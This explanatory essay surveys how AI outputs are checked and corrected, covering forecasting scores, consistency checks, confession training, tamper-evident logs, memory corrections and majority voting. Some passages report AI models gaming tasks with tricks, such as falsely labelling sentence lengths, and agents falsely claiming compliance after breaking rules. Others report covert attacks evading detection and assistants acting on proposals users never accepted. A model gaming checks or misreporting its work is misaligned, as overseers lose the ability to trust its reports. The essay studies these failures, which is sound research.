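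Training on forecasts usually uses events that are already over. The model is given only news from before a cutoff date, and a separate program settles the question from later news. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. In that paper, the program that settles the question isn't given the model's forecast, so a persuasive argument can't influence the result.

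Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 such questions and tested it on 965 others. Its Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting 28.5 percent, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The model seems to have learned mostly how confident to be. The average gap between its probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 11 percentage points to 6, but its ability to rank events that happened above events that didn't improved only from 72 to 75 percent, where guessing would give 50. Training with four other proper scoring rules produced models that behaved noticeably differently, although in theory all five rules reward the same honest report. The worst of the four left the gap at 10 points.

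Training can also improve how well a system finds evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search dated news articles and forecast the same event on several dates as news came in. On questions that often had several possible outcomes, its accuracy rose from 41.6 to 50.5 percent and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores run higher because the squared errors are added up across outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Tests that swapped in evidence collected by other versions of the agent showed that both its searching and its judgment had improved.

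Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, compares AI bots with professional human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the questions for January to May 2026 included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 15. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question over the summer. That is effectively a tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

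The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark in July 2026. Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests), disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It argues that the questions are short-term and that the AI systems rely on market prices, so their forecasts follow the market even when it overreacts. The firm has an interest in the outcome, and its remark that Metaculus's professionals win "by a large margin" no longer fits the last two seasons. But a good record on questions that close within months is weak evidence about a claim for 2040.

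### Claims that no event will settle in time

Many claims will be proved right or wrong too late to help, and others, such as claims about what would have happened under a different policy, will never be settled. A consistency check can still test them to some extent. Software asks the system several related questions, each in a separate session, and checks whether the answers are consistent. If the system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, we can tell before the election that at least one answer is wrong.

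*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures how bad an inconsistency is by how much a gambler could win from it. If a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning an election, a gambler could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the Democrats win and the other a dollar if the Republicans do. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The paper's measure is a more elaborate version of this guaranteed profit. A pair of answers fails if it is at least as inconsistent as probabilities of 50 and 60 percent for an event and its opposite.

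They applied ten checks to eight language models. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the simplest check, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite, more than half the time. They then tested whether the more consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The table shows the correlations for four of the checks on two sets of questions, one from forecasting websites and one generated from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that consistency predicted accuracy perfectly.

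| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Chance of A, times chance of B if A happens, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposite | Chances of A and not-A add up to 100 percent | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either | Chance of A or B is at least that of the likelier one, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
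| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The condition check is the most informative. In the warehouse example, a system might give a 60 percent chance that the landlord renews the lease and a 90 percent chance that the lamps pay for themselves if the lease is renewed. It should then give a 54 percent chance that both happen, and a system that gets this right probably has some grasp of how the two are connected. Part of the checks' correlation with forecasting accuracy exists only because better models do better at everything. Scores on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the ten checks combined.

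Paleka and colleagues also tried using the checks to improve forecasts. They had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then adjusted its forecasts until a gambler could no longer profit from their inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they did not become reliably more accurate. Forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a system that answers 50 percent to every question always passes the opposite and paraphrase checks.

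Consistency checks are "necessary, but not sufficient", as Cook puts it in *Automation and Validation*. They can catch an invention that contradicts the model's other answers. Asking Grok for the date of the plea agreement in a separate session might have exposed the false passage about Savage, but his other phantom articles may not have contradicted anything. A model that is consistently wrong about a subject will also pass. A failed check shows that one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

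### Asking a model to report its own failings

A model may have information about its output that nobody else has, such as that it took a shortcut. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for getting a model to put this on record. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate "confession" that lists the task's requirements and whether the answer met each one. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it earned for the task.

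Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that games its task might still confess. On a hard programming problem, an honest attempt might pass the tests 10 percent of the time and a trick 50 percent of the time, so training will favor the trick. An admission that points to the trick is easy to write and verify. If a false denial would fool the judge of the confession half the time, training will favor the admission as long as the judge accepts it more often than that.

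An experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task called for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length. The first sentence had eleven words. As the model learned tricks like this, the judge got worse at spotting failed answers. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100 percent in cases where the answer had broken the rules.

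Other teams have reported large effects from similar training. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models to admit factual lies and then questioned them about hidden objectives. Detection rose from 0 to 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 1. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak cut the share of successful covert attacks that went undetected from 56 to 6 percent for GPT-4.1. However, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the training used in *Spilling the Beans* causes a model to make more factual mistakes on similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such damage by confining the training for honest reporting to a small set of additional weights, which the software switches off while the main model works.

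Without special training, an agent's reports are least reliable when it has cheated or broken a rule, which is when they matter most. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions tasks in which the tests conflicted with the instructions. About 83 percent of the final reports mentioned the conflict when the agent had not cheated, compared with 51 percent when it had. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined reports from agents that had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely stated that it had complied in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. The models that broke the most rules tended to admit it least.

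Some confessions are also false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), when asked about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, Llama 3.3 70B admitted to them in 17.5 to 20 percent of questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model made up a detailed, sinister-sounding goal, drawing the specifics largely from the wording of the question. General questions about character are even less useful than questions about a particular task. When *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in a described situation, their answers correlated at only 0.04 with what they did.

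Even an honest confession covers only the failures the model recognizes. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess to breaking a requirement out of confusion than to breaking one on purpose. They also warn that a model may answer everything on the form truthfully but leave out a problem the form doesn't ask about. So confessions help with cheating and corner-cutting, but much less with systematic errors that the model misses even when it rechecks its work.

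### Logs that reveal alterations

A record of claims is of little use if its keeper can change it later, as happened with Grokipedia's log of suggestions. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. For each new entry, software computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Changing even one character of an old entry therefore changes its hash and every hash after it.

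The keeper could still alter an entry and recompute every later hash, so the latest hash has to go regularly to someone the keeper doesn't control, such as a customer, a regulator or a newspaper. Anyone who holds last month's hash can recompute the log's hashes up to that point and see whether the result matches. The method can't show whether an entry was true when the system made it or reveal a claim the system never logged.

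The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier changed the timetable. Most of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

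The Act requires an activity log. Its most detailed list is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. This would help someone trace a wrongful match after the victim complained. But the list does not include how confident the system was or whether the match was right, so an operator could keep a compliant log for years without learning from it that a tenth of the matches were wrong.

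### Acting on the record

A scored log doesn't improve any output until a person, a training process or an automatic rule acts on it. Metaculus's summer results show how much can depend on this. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, while the team of the ten best bots trailed by only 0.26. Anyone who had ignored the scores and averaged every bot would have thrown away nearly all of that advantage. (Someone choosing bots in advance would have had only earlier scores to go by, so the real benefit of choosing would have been smaller.)

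Training can use a system's scores without anyone reading them. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent predicts real events, and once the outcomes are known, its Brier scores become the reward for further training. Its accuracy generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. This is about as close as current systems come to correcting their errors without a person objecting, though people still had to build the training loop and decide which questions to include.

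Having a model read the record and decide whom to trust is riskier. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave three models a verified record and asked whether a source reporting to them was honest. They recognized a lying source in 93 to 100 percent of cases but an honest one in only 42 to 84 percent. Qwen 72B gave the most suspicious result. If 90 of 100 sources were honest, it would catch all ten liars but fail to clear about 52 of the honest sources.

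Simple arithmetic can do better where claims have been settled. Suppose a company suspends a system whenever at least 4 of its last 20 claims with a stated confidence of 95 percent were wrong. A system that is right 95 percent of the time would fail this test about 1.6 percent of the time. The system that reports 95 percent confidence when it has 70 would fail about 89 percent of the time. The company could also keep the system running and have software replace each "95 percent" with the 70 percent that the record supports. This wouldn't make the claims more accurate, but a release gate that required 90 percent confidence would then hold them back.

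These figures assume that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. If all 20 depend on the same forecast of this winter's electricity price, one error in that forecast can make them all wrong, and the rule will then suspend a well-calibrated system.

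## When an error is corrected, does the correction last?

Suppose the warehouse owner reads the model's report and objects that the lamps burn for 2,000 hours a year, not 3,000. The model corrects the annual saving to 400 × 40 × 2,000 = 32 million watt-hours, or 32,000 kilowatt-hours instead of 48,000. A month later, it drafts the company's budget using the old figure of 48,000 kilowatt-hours.

A retained correction is one that the system stores so that it affects later outputs. For this to happen, the model must accept the correction, the software must store it, a later session must retrieve it, and the model must apply it only where it fits. For example, a correction about one warehouse's hours may be wrong for another that runs all night. If each of the four steps works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent of the time.

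### Getting the model to accept it

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested whether a model would accept corrections under nearly ideal conditions. One model, the solver, answered a question. A second model had the right answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. If the solver was wrong, the second model explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and the solver tried again, up to ten times.

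With the explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73 percent of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with about 47 percent when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But every solver leveled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback it got. Even the best solvers fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

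Poor feedback explains only a minority of the failures. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model sort the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten attempts. Depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, 63 to 100 percent of these errors persisted despite clear and accurate feedback. The 100 percent figures include AIME, which has only 30 problems, so they rest on a handful of errors. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a solver that ruled out each rejected option would reach the right answer by its fourth attempt, but the models often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had shown that these were wrong.

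The cause is unknown. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not explain which errors persisted, and different models got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped but did not close the gap. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may use feedback better.

The wording and timing of an objection also matter. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, used shopping lists such as 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which come to $46. A false remark that the pens cost $27 in total led the model to answer $55, and later turns used that answer. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that something was wrong produced the right total in 42 percent of runs after one such turn and 4 percent after eight. An objection that named the pens subtotal, without giving the right figure, worked in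 79 percent of runs after one turn and 50 percent after eight. Each percentage comes from only 24 runs, but the advantage of a specific objection fits Savage's experience with Grokipedia, where a narrow request succeeded after a broad one had failed.

### Notes that keep the total and lose the prices

Many memory features compress a session into a short note and insert it into later contexts. In Kwon's main experiment, a new session received only such a note and a request to recheck the pens. Software wrote the notes from templates, so that they differed only in what they kept:

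- A conclusion-only note recorded the total of $55 and dropped the prices and quantities.
- A source-first note kept the prices and quantities and dropped the total.
- A padded note was a conclusion-only note with enough filler to make it at least as long as the source-first one.

With the most compressed notes, the source-first version led to the right total in 99 percent of runs with Llama and all runs with Grok 4.3. The other two versions never did, which is almost true by definition, since no model can get from $55 to $46 without the prices. Someone can fix a note without the prices only by supplying the right total, and even then Claude Opus 4.8 adopted it in 22 percent of runs and declined to answer in the rest.

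More surprisingly, four of the eight models that Kwon tested did worse with the conclusion-only note than with an empty one. Llama and Grok, for example, always declined to answer when the note was empty, but stated a wrong total in 17 and 57 percent of runs, respectively, when it contained only the conclusion. The other four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both cases.

Those four were writing free text, where declining is easy. Programs often require a model to fill in a number, and when Kwon made the field mandatory, all six models tested repeated the old total, in 49 to 100 percent of runs. When the note was empty, their forced guesses never matched the old total. A form for unattended use should therefore have a way to enter "insufficient information". Passing a case to a human helps only if someone is there to take it. In a simulated online store, GPT-5.4 always passed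 the case on when it could, but made the wrong exchange 79 percent of the time when it had to act.

Keeping the source is harder without a template that already marks the right figures. Kwon tried a single prompt that asks a model to keep what a later reader would need to recompute the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the notes, corrections succeeded in 49 to 88 percent of runs, depending on the task and on which model read them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and read the notes, corrections succeeded on all the arithmetic problems. Having a stronger model write an ordinary running summary also raised the success rate on arithmetic, from 38 to 88 percent, so part of the trouble is poor summarizing.

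The source also has to fit in the note. A 300-character note had room for about five items, and a 600-character note for about fourteen. When even one item was missing, no correction succeeded. In all 96 runs, Opus added up the remaining items and presented the result as the full total. When the note also recorded how many of the original items it contained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined in 94 of 96 runs, but Llama did so in only 6. It is safer to have software recompute the total from the shortened note before saving it, and reject the note if the total has changed. This check caught all 456 incomplete notes.

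Irrelevant details can cause the same loss. When the lists included items the shopper had considered but not bought, notes that simply kept items in order ran out of room for the purchases. The recomputing check cannot show whether a reader will find the right items in a cluttered note, though this rarely mattered in Kwon's tests.

Errors spread when each note builds on the last. In a chain of eight purchases that began with a false subtotal, about seven of the eight running totals were wrong when the notes were conclusion-only. Without the false subtotal, none were wrong. With source-first notes, a final correction succeeded in roughly 70 percent of chains of four purchases, but in no chain of eight, because the items no longer fit.

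All of Kwon's problems have a short source that determines the answer. So does the warehouse's electricity saving, which can be calculated from the number of lamps, the watts saved and the hours. Deciding what to keep for the recommendation to replace the lamps is harder, because that recommendation may depend on the lease, the company's cash and things that nobody mentioned.

### Proposals that turn into instructions

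A note can also misrecord who decided something. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user each time. If the user agrees, the assistant should decline a pitch that arrives weeks later, but if the user ignores the offer and talks about something else, the assistant should ask first.

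Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios of this type and gave a model credit only if it acted correctly in both versions. Even with the complete conversation history, four models did so in only 3 to 14 percent of pairs. Two personal assistants with their own memory features, Hermes and OpenJarvis, did little better. One reason may be that they recorded 86 to 100 percent of the ignored proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning memory on made the assistants 4 to 14 points more likely to carry out a proposal the user had never accepted.

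A system that corrects itself could make the same mistake. If a reviewing model suggests a change that nobody adopts, a later session may find the suggestion in the notes and treat it as settled.

More reasoning helped little without a record of what the user had accepted. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek got 7 percent of pairs right when given only the proposals, and 73 percent when the input also stated whether the user had accepted each one. Chen and colleagues therefore added a ledger that lists each proposal, who made it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and a check before any consequential action. With one memory system, these additions reduced unauthorized actions from 44 to 8 percent for Qwen and from 30 to 9 percent for DeepSeek. Even with the ledger, Qwen handled both versions correctly in only 51 percent of pairs.

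### Old errors that stay in the notes

A stored correction has no effect until a later session retrieves it, and the error it was meant to replace is often still in storage and may be retrieved instead. A common search method represents each stored passage as a list of numbers and returns the passages closest in meaning to the request. Kwon stored the turns of the shopping conversations this way. Searching with the correction led to the right total in 6 percent of runs, and searching for the original items and prices did so in 9 percent. The prices appeared once in each conversation, while the wrong total appeared repeatedly. A source-first note of the same conversations led to the right total in 97 percent of runs.

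Other systems also commonly fail to find stored information. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that remembers conversations with text and images, and traced 394 of its wrong answers to the step where the error began. Retrieval accounted for 34 percent, writing the record for 18 percent and updating it for 10 percent. In the remaining 38 percent, the assistant had retrieved the right records but still answered wrongly.

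A user's mistaken claim passes through the same steps as a correction, and the software has no simple way to tell them apart. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call the result persistent sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user, and it becomes persistent when an agent saves the user's claim and relies on it in later sessions. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user insists that nobody should ever discard belongings, and the agent saves this as a preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent writes one that tells them to catalog and keep everything.

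Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 percent of runs if the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent if it had not. The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were already more likely to rely on. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. Newer models relied on such claims less often, though saving still raised their rate from 16.8 to 40.8 percent. In 38.8 percent of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a fact.

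Mao and colleagues then tried to undo the damage with one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim after two turns of each correction.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
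| An instruction tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Retracting the claim in conversation worked least well, presumably because the retraction often didn't make it into the notes. Editing the notes brought failures down to about the level of runs in which the agent had saved nothing, even though about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterward. Some of those claims may have remained next to the user's correction, which would help a later session that read both. Strongly instructing the agent not to save such claims worked about as well as editing the notes.

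Treating every note as unverified did best, but the benchmark tests only claims that the agent should not rely on. An agent that distrusts all its notes will also distrust the good corrections, so the owner would have to explain the lamps' hours again every month.

Some agents rewrite a single summary after every action, but an error can still persist through several rewrites. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed a small model through a simulated house. According to its summary, it was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance, but its observations showed that it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The next rewrite corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. That claim stayed in the summary through several more observations of an empty pot, then became vague and finally dropped out without being corrected. In the meantime, the summary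 had the wrong room again. Choi and colleagues picked this episode after the fact, so it shows that such errors can persist but not how often they do.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues give a rough idea of how often errors persist. They planted 133 false values in an assistant's records and let the conversations continue. At the end, 80 percent of the false values were still in memory. They led to wrong answers in 45 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent after a harmless edit, and nearly all of the wrong answers cited the false record as evidence. The errors did far less harm when another record or an image still supported the right answer, which is a practical reason to keep some redundancy in memory even though it takes up space.

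### Using a correction only where it fits

A correction that is right for one task can be wrong for the next. Suppose someone asks a model for everyone in a database who is at least 18, and the model searches for "age > 18". If the ages are 17, 18, 18, 19 and 30, the search finds two people instead of four. Changing the condition to "age >= 18" fixes it. If the model then saves "use >= for ages" as a rule, it will wrongly include 18-year-olds when someone asks for people older than 18.

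*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to explain a memory that stores only tested corrections. After a failed action, the system proposes up to four small changes and runs each one from a copy of the original state (in the example, the same database). If a change improves the result, the system can store the old and new versions, their results, and the conditions for using the correction. In the example, the condition is that the request includes the boundary value, as a request for "at least" some number does. On a later task, the model drafts its own answer before the software looks for corrections whose conditions match. A small trained program then chooses one or none of them.

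With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this memory improved two kinds of agent on all 12 benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming, formal proof and database queries, by an average of 12.6 points. The full gain required both testing the corrections and storing them. On a subset of the benchmarks, the simpler agent gained 18.5 points with both, 5.2 when it stored proposed corrections without testing them, and 7.1 when it tested changes without storing them for later tasks.

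The conditions matter most on look-alike tasks, which resemble an earlier task but need a different answer, like the request for people strictly above 18. The system still retrieved a correction for 91.5 percent of these tasks. Using memory made the outcome worse in 11.8 percent of cases, and in 34.2 percent when Pu and colleagues removed the conditions from the stored records. When they deliberately offered valid corrections on the wrong tasks, the result was a loss of about one point instead of a gain of 18.5.

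A larger memory isn't necessarily better. A competing system that extracts general strategies from past attempts improved at first, then got worse as it processed more tasks. COUNTERMEM kept improving up to 200 tasks, the most that Pu and colleagues tried. However, it works only where software can restore the earlier situation and run a test, and the test itself may leave out part of what is required. A stored correction can also go out of date when the database or the requirements change.

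When no program can test a correction, the system has to infer from the wording how widely it applies. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system from Huawei that sorts users' corrections by whether they apply only to the current task, under stated conditions or in the long term. It doesn't store the first group as lasting memories. The owner's remark about 2,000 hours would belong in the second group, with the name of the warehouse attached, but a model does the sorting and may file the remark as a fact about all lamps.

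### Changing the weights instead

All these methods store text without changing the model's weights, but a developer can also put a correction into the weights. Retraining on feedback adjusts them to make the corrected answers more likely. Knowledge editing tries to find the weights that most affect one fact, such as the date of a plea agreement, and changes only those.

A correction in the weights applies to every user and needs no retrieval. Unlike a stored note about one date, it may also improve answers on subjects that the training barely touched, as in Tsui's experiment with examples of self-correction.

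But harm can spread the same way. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, rewarding a model only for right answers made its confidence less reliable on other questions. The honesty training that Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied led to more factual mistakes. Both kinds of training improved what they targeted, and the harm showed up only in tests of something else.

Knowledge editing can harm a model even though it changes less. According to the research that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues summarize, a handful of edits can succeed, but after more than a few, models get worse at unrelated questions and on general tests. New training can also overwrite old knowledge, especially where the two conflict. Their summary covers work up to early 2025, and editing methods may have improved since. If the limit still holds, nobody could keep a model up to date by editing in corrections as fast as Grokipedia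 received them.

A correction stored as text is also easier to undo. The owner can read the note about the lamps and delete it. Nobody can tell what an edit changed by inspecting the weights, so a developer has to run a wide range of old questions before and after each update. Restoring the earlier weights also removes every correction made since. It therefore makes sense to store a correction as text first, and to train on it only after it has proved useful in many tasks. Most companies that use a commercial model have little choice anyway, because they can't edit its weights directly.

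### Corrections that no person supplies

In many of these experiments, the researchers supplied the correction. The second model in the feedback experiment had the answer key, Kwon's objection pointed to the pens, and Mao's simulated users took back their own claims. A system without human readers needs another source of corrections. COUNTERMEM gets them from tests, and a forecaster can get them from events. For much of what an assistant remembers, no test or event can supply a correction, so the system has only the memory itself and whatever original material it has kept.

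Jiang, Liao and colleagues tested how well a model could repair its own memory without being told whether its answers were right. In one example, a record labels a photo of a wallflower as a frangipani, so the assistant returns that photo when the user asks for frangipani. After each answer, the model lists the facts it needed and looks for them in the records it retrieved, then in records the search ranked lower, and then in earlier versions of the records. If it still can't find a fact, or every version has it wrong, it rewrites the record from the original conversation. The software accepts the model's diagnosis only if the evidence it cites exists.

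This fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers, or 20.1 percent, and broke 44 of 1,244 right ones, or 3.5 percent. Accuracy rose from 72.7 to 75.6 percent. By the same formula as for any second look, these rates break even at

0.201 / (0.201 + 0.035) ≈ 85 percent,

so an assistant that was already right more often than that would lose accuracy from the repairs if the rates stayed the same. The software also discarded each repair before the next question, which means that the experiment can't show whether a repaired record would have helped later or caused new errors.

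The method works best when the right information still exists somewhere, for example in an older version of a record. It does much worse when the memory contains a plausible false value. When such a value had led to a wrong answer, the model found nothing wrong with the value two-thirds of the time. If the assistant had kept no photo of the wallflower and every version of the record called it a frangipani, each check would have confirmed the label.

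## Can a system without memory be corrected at all?

Many AI systems keep no memory between sessions that anyone could correct. Each session starts with only the model's fixed weights and the text it receives. A model that sorts a company's mail overnight often works this way, with a separate call for each message. If a clerk tells it in the morning that it filed forty invoices as advertising, the complaint will not carry over to the next night's calls.

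Someone who objects to an output may only want that output corrected. Redundancy can do this, sometimes remarkably well, even when the system has no memory. Preventing the system from repeating the error is harder, because something outside the session has to change.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how a machine could give dependable results if each of its parts sometimes failed at random. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he suspected this was possible because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy components.

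His simplest method is to give the same input to three identical machines and accept the result that at least two of them produce. The component that counts the votes can fail too. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the vote counter fails with probability ε, the accepted result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. Suppose the vote counter fails 1 percent of the time. Machines that are wrong 10 percent of the time then give a combined result that is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. Voting again on three such results brings the figure down to 1.4 percent, and further rounds bring it to just above 1 percent. It can't go lower, because the result is never more reliable than the last component that handles it.

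If the machines start wrong 60 percent of the time, the same procedure raises the error rate to 65 percent, then 71, and eventually to about 99, because voting makes the more common answer even more common.

Von Neumann got below the 1 percent floor by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and adding components that push each bundle back toward its majority value before errors build up. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that failed once in 200 operations, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered the technique impractical for the machines of his day.

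The calculation assumes that a part is equally likely to fail whatever its input, which von Neumann himself called unrealistic. It also requires failures to stay independent. He warned that when a circuit's output returns to its own input without reshuffling, it can happen that "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them". A system without memory has an advantage here, because a new call can't inherit a mistake unless someone puts it in the text.

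### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied redundancy to a language model solving the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99 percent of the moves right would typically make a mistake within the first hundred or so.

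Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call supplied the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned one move and the new position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. Software repeated each call until one answer had *k* more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

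The effect of this rule is easy to calculate when a step has one right answer, with probability *p*, and one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The first sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its reverse. Because this ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, it gives the odds for the whole contest, and the right answer wins with probability

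1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table shows the lead needed for at least a 90 percent chance of a million steps without an error, and the average number of votes each step would take.

| Accuracy of a single call | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | about 20,000 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | |

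At 99 percent accuracy, raising the lead from three to four increases the chance of a faultless run from 36 percent to 99 percent. Longer tasks require only a slightly larger lead, and a billion steps would need a lead of five.

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in a thousand steps, so Meyerson and colleagues required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and the first few votes settled nearly all the steps.

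The task had to be divided into single moves because voting only works if separate attempts can give the same answer. Two attempts at the whole puzzle would almost never match on all million moves, so almost no answer would get a second vote. Voting after every move also removes an error before the next step can build on it, as von Neumann's restoring components do.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Every move has exactly one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve it, and they supplied the strategy, so the experiment tests whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can devise one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, models had to divide up the problem themselves. With enough voting, the system got every five-digit problem right and about 95 percent of six-digit problems. Nobody yet knows how many useful tasks can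 be split this way. It is hard to see, for example, how to split the decision about replacing the warehouse's lamps into single steps.

### More votes for the wrong answer

Step 10,241 of the million took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the list for the last peg ran from 14 down to 2, so disk 2 was on top. In some of the answers, the model read the list from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and put disk 13 on that peg, which is illegal. The right answer gradually took the lead. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

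Discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format had reduced the number of such steps. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong about 10 percent of the time. More importantly, discarding suspect answers made the first two votes on a step less likely to both be wrong.

If the wrong reading had been slightly more common than the right one, voting would have made things worse. When each vote has a 40 percent chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to a single wrong one, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 16 percent, and a lead of eight reduces it to 4 percent. With several wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if no wrong answer is more popular. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the right one's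 chance of winning falls to zero as the number of votes grows.

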